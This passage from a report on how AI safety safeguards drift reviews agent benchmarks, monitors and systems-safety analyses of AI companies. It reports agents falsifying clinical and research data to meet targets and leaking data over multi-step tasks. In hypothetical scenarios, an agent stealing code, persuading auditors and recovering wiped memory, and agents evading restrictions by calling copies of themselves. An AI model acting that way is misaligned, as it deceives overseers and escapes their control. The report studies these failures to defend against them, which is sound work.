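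These players could see exactly how much risk they had taken on, whereas a real AI company may badly misjudge its own risk. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but other people may bear most of the harm when a company has one. The players could also see whether their rival had been safe, which OpenAI's leaders say they often can't. A company in that position might become careless to match a rival that is actually being careful. On the other hand, regulators, concern for reputation and objections from employees can restrain companies.

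The players also chose explicitly between a safe option and an unsafe one, unlike the valve crew at the chemical plant. So the experiment gives modest support to the idea that one developer's risk-taking encourages another's, but provides little evidence about gradual changes that nobody recognises as a choice.

### Agents with a target to meet

AI agents can also face pressure to perform. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios that give an agent a task, ethical or legal constraints, and a performance target. In one, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial has to invite at least 50 eligible people a day. Only 30 of the 55 patients on file qualify, and the other 25 have a test result slightly above the limit. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated these results as data-entry errors without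 evidence and replaced them with invented ones.

Each scenario has two versions, one that presents the target as desirable and one that orders the agent to meet it. A panel of AI models judged whether each agent had intentionally broken a constraint.

| Model | All runs | Target as an incentive | Target as an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
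| GPT-5.5 | 21.2% | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 25.0% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 28.8% | 27.5% | 30.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.8% | 22.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Minimax-M2.7 | 35.9% | 30.8% | 41.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.2% | 27.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.8% | 42.5% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 43.8% | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.8% | 56.4% | 69.2% |

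Across all matched pairs of runs, agents broke a constraint about 34% of the time under an order and 29% under an incentive, so the stronger wording made only a modest difference. Because both versions include a target, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the same agents would have broken the rules without one.

Most of the agents seemed to understand the ethics. Li and colleagues later showed each of the eleven models that had committed violations a record of its own, and seven of them called at least 82% of their violations unethical. A developer that only asked a model whether an action was wrong would get a reassuring answer that poorly predicted what the model would do at work.

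Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5.1 broke constraints in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 21.2%, while Grok's rate rose from 40.0% in version 4.1 to 62.8% in version 4.20. The changes in seven other model families were too small to distinguish from chance. This supports reassessing the risks whenever a developer replaces a model, even if the new one has better safety training.

Agents' behavior also varied with the job. They manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in 4.5% when applying to renew a research grant, although the two tasks involved nearly the same steps. This is only one pair of scenarios, and Li and colleagues can't say for certain what caused the difference. Still, the result suggests that developers can't assume a test result from one job holds in a similar one. The scenarios are also artificial, and no human checked the AI judges' scores.

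These agents face something like Rasmussen's gradients, but they do not migrate. Each run starts afresh and lasts at most 50 steps, so falsifying records in one run doesn't make it easier in the next. Migration would require people to make changes based on the agent's results, which the benchmark doesn't test. For example, a clinic's managers might see that the agent always reaches 50 patients, raise the target to 60, and move the person who used to check the records to another job.

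### Drift within a single task

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses "safety drift" for a much faster process, in which a series of steps each look safe but together cause harm. For example, an agent might read customer emails, save a summary, and then send the summary outside the company with personal details still in it.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet carried out 40 simulated tasks several times each, producing 357 records that averaged about eight steps. After each step, the researchers classified the agent's situation by the most sensitive data it had read, the most powerful tool it had used, and whether anyone could undo its actions. They used these classifications to estimate the chance of moving from each level of risk to the others, and from this the chance of a violation within the next few steps.

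Their results depended heavily on the kind of work. They recorded violations in all 100 runs of research and communication tasks and in 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 4 of 90 system administration runs and 2 of 67 debugging runs. The first figure is probably too high, because they classified runs by the tools an agent used and could not check what it had written. An email could count as a leak even if the agent had removed everything sensitive.

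Dhodapkar and Pishori also state that every unsupervised agent will eventually cause a violation. This follows from their model, in which the chance of a violation never falls to zero. If an agent has a chance p of causing a violation at each step, its chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches 1 as n grows. If p is 0.1%, this chance reaches 50% after about 700 steps. The claim is therefore less alarming than it sounds, unless the chance per step is high or the agent runs for a very long time.

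A monitor based on the researchers' model caught 36 of 38 violations in a separate set of runs, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of 34 safe runs. An AI judge that looked at each step on its own caught only 20 of the violations. The comparison favours the monitor because it uses the same classification the researchers used to define a violation, but the result still shows why checking each action separately can fail.

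A monitor like this could work as a leading indicator within a task, but it could miss drift in the organisation around it. Suppose a company gives its agents access to slightly more sensitive files each month, so that more tasks begin at a high level of risk. If the company kept adjusting the monitor to reduce alarms, it might come to treat that level as normal.

### A monitor that doesn't keep up

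Krasnovsky tested what happens when a monitor's categories go out of date, using a demonstration program that looks up product and currency information. The program retries failed requests. A retry may succeed, but too many can overload a system, so engineers limit them.

Krasnovsky's formula compares the retries with the limit:

m = ρ − r

The share of attempts that are retries is r, the highest share the engineers allow is ρ, and the remaining margin is m = ρ − r. If there are 100 first attempts and 20 retries, r is 20 out of 120, or 16.7%. If ρ is 50%, m is 33.3 percentage points.

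The change in the margin is the change in the limit minus the change in the retries:

Δm = Δρ − Δr

The margin falls to 3.3 points if the engineers lower the limit from 50% to 20% while the program behaves as before, or if the limit stays at 50% and the program's retries rise to 46.7%. Someone who saw only the margin couldn't tell which had happened. Rasmussen's diagram mostly describes changes in practice, not in the limit.

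In eight test runs of about three minutes each, Krasnovsky split, replaced and merged parts of the program and revised the limits. One monitor kept its original limits and list of parts, while two others received updates. Each monitor had 362 chances to judge whether retries were within the limit.

| | Fixed monitor | Each updated monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements it could make | 129 | 304 |
| Fully correct judgements | 80 | 304 |
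| Wrong decisions about the limit | 48 | 0 |

The fixed monitor could not answer in most cases, and more than a third of the answers it gave were wrong about the limit. A missing answer is arguably less dangerous than a wrong one, because an engineer who gets no reading at least knows that something needs fixing.

The test was very favourable to the updated monitors because Krasnovsky recorded which new parts replaced which old ones and supplied the revised limits. It shows how useful it is to pass on known changes, but not how quickly anyone would notice an unreported one. The failures were also scripted, and Krasnovsky hasn't yet shown that crossing these limits leads to a real breakdown.

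The formula could still help people who maintain AI risk lists. Suppose a developer decides that its low risk rating for a coding agent holds as long as users approve no more than 50% of commands without reading them. At first the share is 30%, which leaves a margin of 20 points. A year later, the share has risen to 35%, and the developer has lowered the limit to 40% because the agent can now reach customer databases. The margin is now 5 points. Users becoming less careful accounts for 5 of the 15 points lost, so a developer that watched only its users would have missed the 10 points lost to the agent's new access.

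Nobody has established what these limits should be for AI agents. If the developer sets the limit at 50% and the real danger starts at 20%, users can be past the boundary while still appearing well within the limit. The developer could get a better estimate by planting harmless test commands that users ought to reject and measuring how many they approve as the share of unread commands rises.

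## Systems-safety analyses of AI developers

Krasnovsky's updated monitors did well partly because Krasnovsky recorded every change and supplied the new limits. A real developer would first have to work out what each safeguard depends on. Engineers in aviation and other hazardous industries have methods for this. Dobbe recommended them for AI in 2022, and researchers have since tried them on models of AI companies.

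For a June 2026 study, Carlucci and colleagues based a generic AI company on developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and blog posts, and on the laws that apply to developers. They assumed it had roughly the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe, including sandboxes, automated monitoring and human review of code. They then asked how its staff might still lose control, meaning they could no longer restrict, check, undo or stop an AI agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

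Many traditional methods of safety analysis start from a part that breaks and trace the consequences. Carlucci and colleagues chose methods that can also find accidents in which every part works as designed. They didn't try to calculate probabilities, because there has never been a catastrophic loss of control from which to estimate them.

### Three methods

Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check whether a plan for running a system is complete. For each action in the plan, they ask who takes it and how that person finds out whether it worked. AI companies don't publish such a plan, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public documents. These documents are fairly detailed on monitoring and code review, but much less detailed on who sets the rules that the monitors and sandboxes enforce.

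Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) finds unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to danger in some circumstances. For each command, the analyst asks what would happen if someone failed to give it, gave it when they shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon. For example, a safety team can shut down an agent too late even though nothing has broken, perhaps because the alert was waiting in a queue or the team needed a manager's approval. In the modelled company, a person looks at a flagged session about half an hour after it ends, and by then other software may already be using the agent's code.

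The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with accidents that can happen without an unsafe command. The analyst divides the work into activities and traces how normal variation in one affects the others. Suppose a programmer writes a slightly vague request, and the agent makes a reasonable but wrong guess and explains it convincingly. A reviewer reads the explanation first, then checks that the code does what the agent claims without asking whether that was a good idea. The combination lets a mistake through even though each step is ordinary.

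### Controls that loosen together

One activity in the FRAM model is setting policy. The people who do this decide what the agent can access, when monitoring raises an alert, and how much review each change needs. They also write the agent's standing instructions. If their work drifts, all the safeguards can drift at once.

Carlucci and colleagues use the term "correlated control drift" for safety controls weakening together, and describe how this could happen over weeks and months. Engineers ask for exceptions to the agent's permissions, and the exceptions accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the number of changes grows, so reviewers have less time for each change. Nobody rewrites the standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is made for a sensible reason, but they all reduce the margin of safety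 and respond to the same pressures, such as the wish to get more done and weariness with false alarms.

A simple calculation shows why the shared direction matters. Suppose the permission system, the monitoring and the human reviewers each miss one harmful change in ten, and that they fail independently. Only one harmful change in 1,000 gets past all three. If each then gets slightly worse and misses two in ten, eight in 1,000 get through. Each safeguard has become twice as leaky, but the system has become eight times as leaky. If the agents also produce three times as many changes, and the same share are harmful, the number that get through rises 24-fold. (These numbers are invented.)

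This migration would be hard to spot from inside any one team. Code reviewers judge changes individually, and Carlucci and colleagues found no published role for someone who tracks the combined effect of changes to permissions and rules.

At Zeebrugge, separate departments and companies gradually reduced the safety margin, but in the AI company the same group sets the rules for all the safeguards. The safeguards can therefore weaken together more easily, but that group could also notice the problem if it looked at all the safeguards together.

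### A new model behind old safeguards

The other finding is that when a company replaces the model behind its agent, the agent's behaviour changes overnight but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. According to Carlucci and colleagues, this mismatch could occur if staff start using a new model before the company has fully tested it or built suitable monitors.

When a company replaces a model, its safeguards can immediately be wrong for the new one, even if everybody works as before, with the same permissions, alert thresholds and share of code that people read. Rasmussen's gradual picture doesn't describe this sudden change. In terms of Krasnovsky's formula, the limit falls while practice stays the same.

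OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI noticed this during limited internal use, paused access, and built new tests and monitoring before restoring it.

A safety campaign urging people to be more careful would have done little about this. Developers' existing triggered reviews suit a model replacement better, but they have to cover the safeguards as well as the model. A developer that measures only what the new model can do may leave the old monitoring in place. Carlucci and colleagues propose that if a model's abilities exceed what the safeguards can handle, the company must either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to work they can cover.

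Drift can also make replacing a model more dangerous. If safeguards have been loosening in practice for a year, a company that approves a new model on the assumption that they still work as documented is relying on protection it no longer has.

### Who can order a retreat

The STECA analysis also found that the published documents name an executive-level safety officer who can let staff use a model temporarily before a full audit is complete. The documents say the company can pause or restrict a model, or switch to a weaker one that it trusts more, if it loses confidence in its main system, but they don't name anyone with the authority to do this.

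This could reinforce drift, since someone is responsible for expanding the agent's role but no named person can pull back an AI model already in use. In the detailed model that Carlucci and colleagues built, however, the same safety officer also makes decisions to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

Carlucci and colleagues add that a company may have given someone this job without publishing it. OpenAI was evidently able to pause access to its long-running model. It also reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, pausing some training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold. Senior leaders can probably always stop a project if they are worried enough, but it is less clear what an on-call engineer can do about an ambiguous alert at night. OpenAI's staff were in roughly that position on 27 June.

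### What the study could not confirm

FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, which usually requires watching them. Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to happen. They state that, without operational data, they did not confirm that correlated drift or any of their other findings occurs in practice. They also declined to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity because the public record doesn't contain enough information.

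Carlucci and colleagues therefore describe a plausible mechanism for the second step of the argument about risk lists, that practice moves toward the boundary, but provide no new evidence that this is happening. Other analysts could have modeled the company differently and found different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues also used language models to suggest many of the candidate scenarios, which may have influenced which scenarios they considered. To their credit, they report two patterns they discarded, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

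The attack on Hugging Face the following month provides a rough check on the study, although it began in a test rather than in everyday coding. The study's hazard of mismatched safeguards fits the attack, but it would fit many other incidents too. The STPA model includes only one coding agent, so it would not have led anyone to expect 700 agents to cooperate. Some of the company documents used in the study described behavior closer to what happened. Anthropic had acknowledged that models might find unmonitored channels, and OpenAI had seen agents call other copies of the same model to get around restrictions.

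### What a structured search adds

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, earlier applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case. The sketch describes an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might try to steal confidential code. The company protects itself with human auditors, a weaker model that it trusts to check the agent's work, and a routine that wipes the agent's memory between tasks.

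Mylius chose four unsafe control actions and looked for their causes. In one scenario, the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the company wants an important project finished. The team convinces itself that extra monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. In another, the agent gradually persuades a human auditor to trust it, and nobody rotates the auditors or double-checks their decisions. In a third, the agent stores notes in ordinary files, so after the company wipes its memory, it can recover what it knew.

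The original sketch did not make several of these causes explicit. The delayed shutdown is especially relevant because it includes commercial pressure as part of the hazard. A risk list organised by capability has no obvious category for a manager's desire to finish a project.

But this was not a fair comparison of methods, because the sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive and Mylius was reading it to find what was missing. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A better test would give two teams the same company to analyse and the same number of hours, with only one team using STPA, and then ask outsiders to compare the results.

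The effort required for such an analysis may not be a serious obstacle. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Based on the defects they found, Google judged that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Those incidents involved the reliability of its services, so the result may not apply to AI agents.

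### Watching the assumptions

This kind of analysis produces a record of what has to stay true for each safeguard to work. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposed using that record to choose leading indicators. Companies had spent decades looking for general warning signs, such as a maintenance backlog, with little success. Just before the loss of Columbia, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month, and none helped to predict the accident. Leveson therefore wanted each indicator to test a specific assumption about a specific system.

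Her examples include the collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. Both carried equipment that tells pilots how to avoid a nearby plane. Safety depended on several assumptions, including that two air traffic controllers would be on duty and that airlines would train pilots to follow the equipment if a controller contradicted it. The staffing assumption had been false at night for a while at the centre handling the flights, and the training assumption had been false for a long time at the airline involved. Anyone assigned to check could have discovered either problem before the crash.

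Leveson chooses which assumptions to watch by asking whether they could plausibly fail during the life of the system, without estimating how likely this is. Khlaaf and colleagues rated weapons development "improbable" based on the model's limited coding ability. Leveson's approach would put that assumption on the watch list immediately, since a better model could remove the limit.

For each indicator, the company records the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. Leveson also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned drift. A planned change, such as a model replacement, can serve as a "signpost" that triggers a prepared response. Drift happens without notice, so detecting it requires regular checks.

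There is some evidence that people can use this approach. Other researchers applied a related method to a drinking water treatment plant and identified 43 warning signs, six of which the staff already used. The plant's managers and staff thought 14 were important enough to add to their safety system. This shows that the method can find signs that experienced people consider useful, but not that it prevents accidents. Leveson describes her own experience with the approach as anecdotal.

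### An example with permission exceptions

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that auditors look at the number and age of permission exceptions. For example, a company might rate the risk from its coding agent as low because it assumes the agent reaches customer data only for short, approved jobs. For each job, the company would grant an exception that should end within a month.

At first it grants ten exceptions a month and closes each one on time, so about ten are open at any moment. The table compares two ways this could change over the following year.

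| | Granted each month | Open after a year | Open for over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The company uses agents more, and closes every exception on time | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| The company uses agents as before, but never closes two in every ten | 10 | 32 | 22 |

Distinguishing the last two cases requires knowing the age of the open exceptions as well as their number. In one case, the company is busier but its assumption still holds. In the other, it has given the agent lasting access to data without deciding to. The number still matters, because 32 short exceptions expose more data than ten.

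The company could check every week and reassess the risk rating if more than five exceptions have been open for over a month. In the last case, it would pass that threshold after about four months. With an annual review and no indicator, it might not notice until there were 22 such exceptions.

If the company replaces the model, the number and age of the exceptions stay the same, but all 32 now apply to an agent that nobody considered when granting them. The company would need to treat the replacement as a signpost, and could make every exception lapse when the new model arrives. Engineers would then have to ask again for the ones they still needed.

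### Analyses and indicators can decay too

A hazard analysis describes a system at one time, so it can go out of date, like a risk list. This may already have happened to part of the study by Carlucci and colleagues. Their FRAM analysis relies partly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's descriptions of monitoring that takes place after an agent finishes a session. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting a monitor for its long-running model that could pause a session while the agent was still working.

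Mylius partly answers this objection. In an STPA analysis, each safety claim traces back to particular commands, feedback and hazards, so when something changes, an engineer can see which claims to reconsider. That makes updates easier, but somebody still has to notice the change. Indicators help only with assumptions that people wrote down, so if nobody recorded the assumption that agents won't cooperate, no indicator will show that it has failed.

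Another objection is that indicators are themselves safeguards, and staff can weaken them under the same pressures as the others. Before the 1984 gas leak at the chemical plant in Bhopal, one of the worst industrial disasters in history, managers had switched off a refrigeration unit, most likely to save money. Leveson notes that the plant also raised the temperature at which an alarm would sound, which removed the chance of early warning. An audit two years before the leak had found many of the plant's safety devices inoperable or inadequate, and the company didn't make sure they were fixed.

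The company in the example could do something similar without anyone acting in bad faith. Staff could renew each exception every month so that none looked old. The company could prevent this by measuring each exception's age from the date it first granted the access. Managers could also add the 22 old exceptions to the agent's standard permissions to tidy up. The indicator would improve sharply, but the agent would have the same access as before. To catch this, the company would have to track everything the agent can reach, including through its standard permissions.

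Removing an indicator is sometimes right, as NASA's 600 monthly measurements suggest, but a long period without alerts is a poor reason to do it. The staff in Carlucci and colleagues' drift scenario remove rules for roughly this reason. A monitoring rule for an event that happens once every five years on average has about an 82% chance of producing no alerts for a whole year, even if it works perfectly. It would be safer to test whether the rule detects a harmless planted event, and to drop the rule only if the assumption behind it no longer matters.

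Leveson recommends that companies agree on the response to each indicator before it shows a problem, because people under pressure tend to explain bad news away. She also suggests that people outside the project may have to be responsible for monitoring the indicators and acting on them. NASA's independent technical authority was meant to work this way, but the financial and political pressures on the programme remained. Leveson therefore wanted indicators for the authority itself, such as whether its reviews were taking longer, which might lead engineers to work around it.

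Outside auditors would be harder for a company to pressure. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, because a public list of exceptions could help attackers. Current AI rules don't generally require this. An auditor who received the figures every quarter could see that 22 old exceptions had disappeared at once and ask whether the agent had lost the access.
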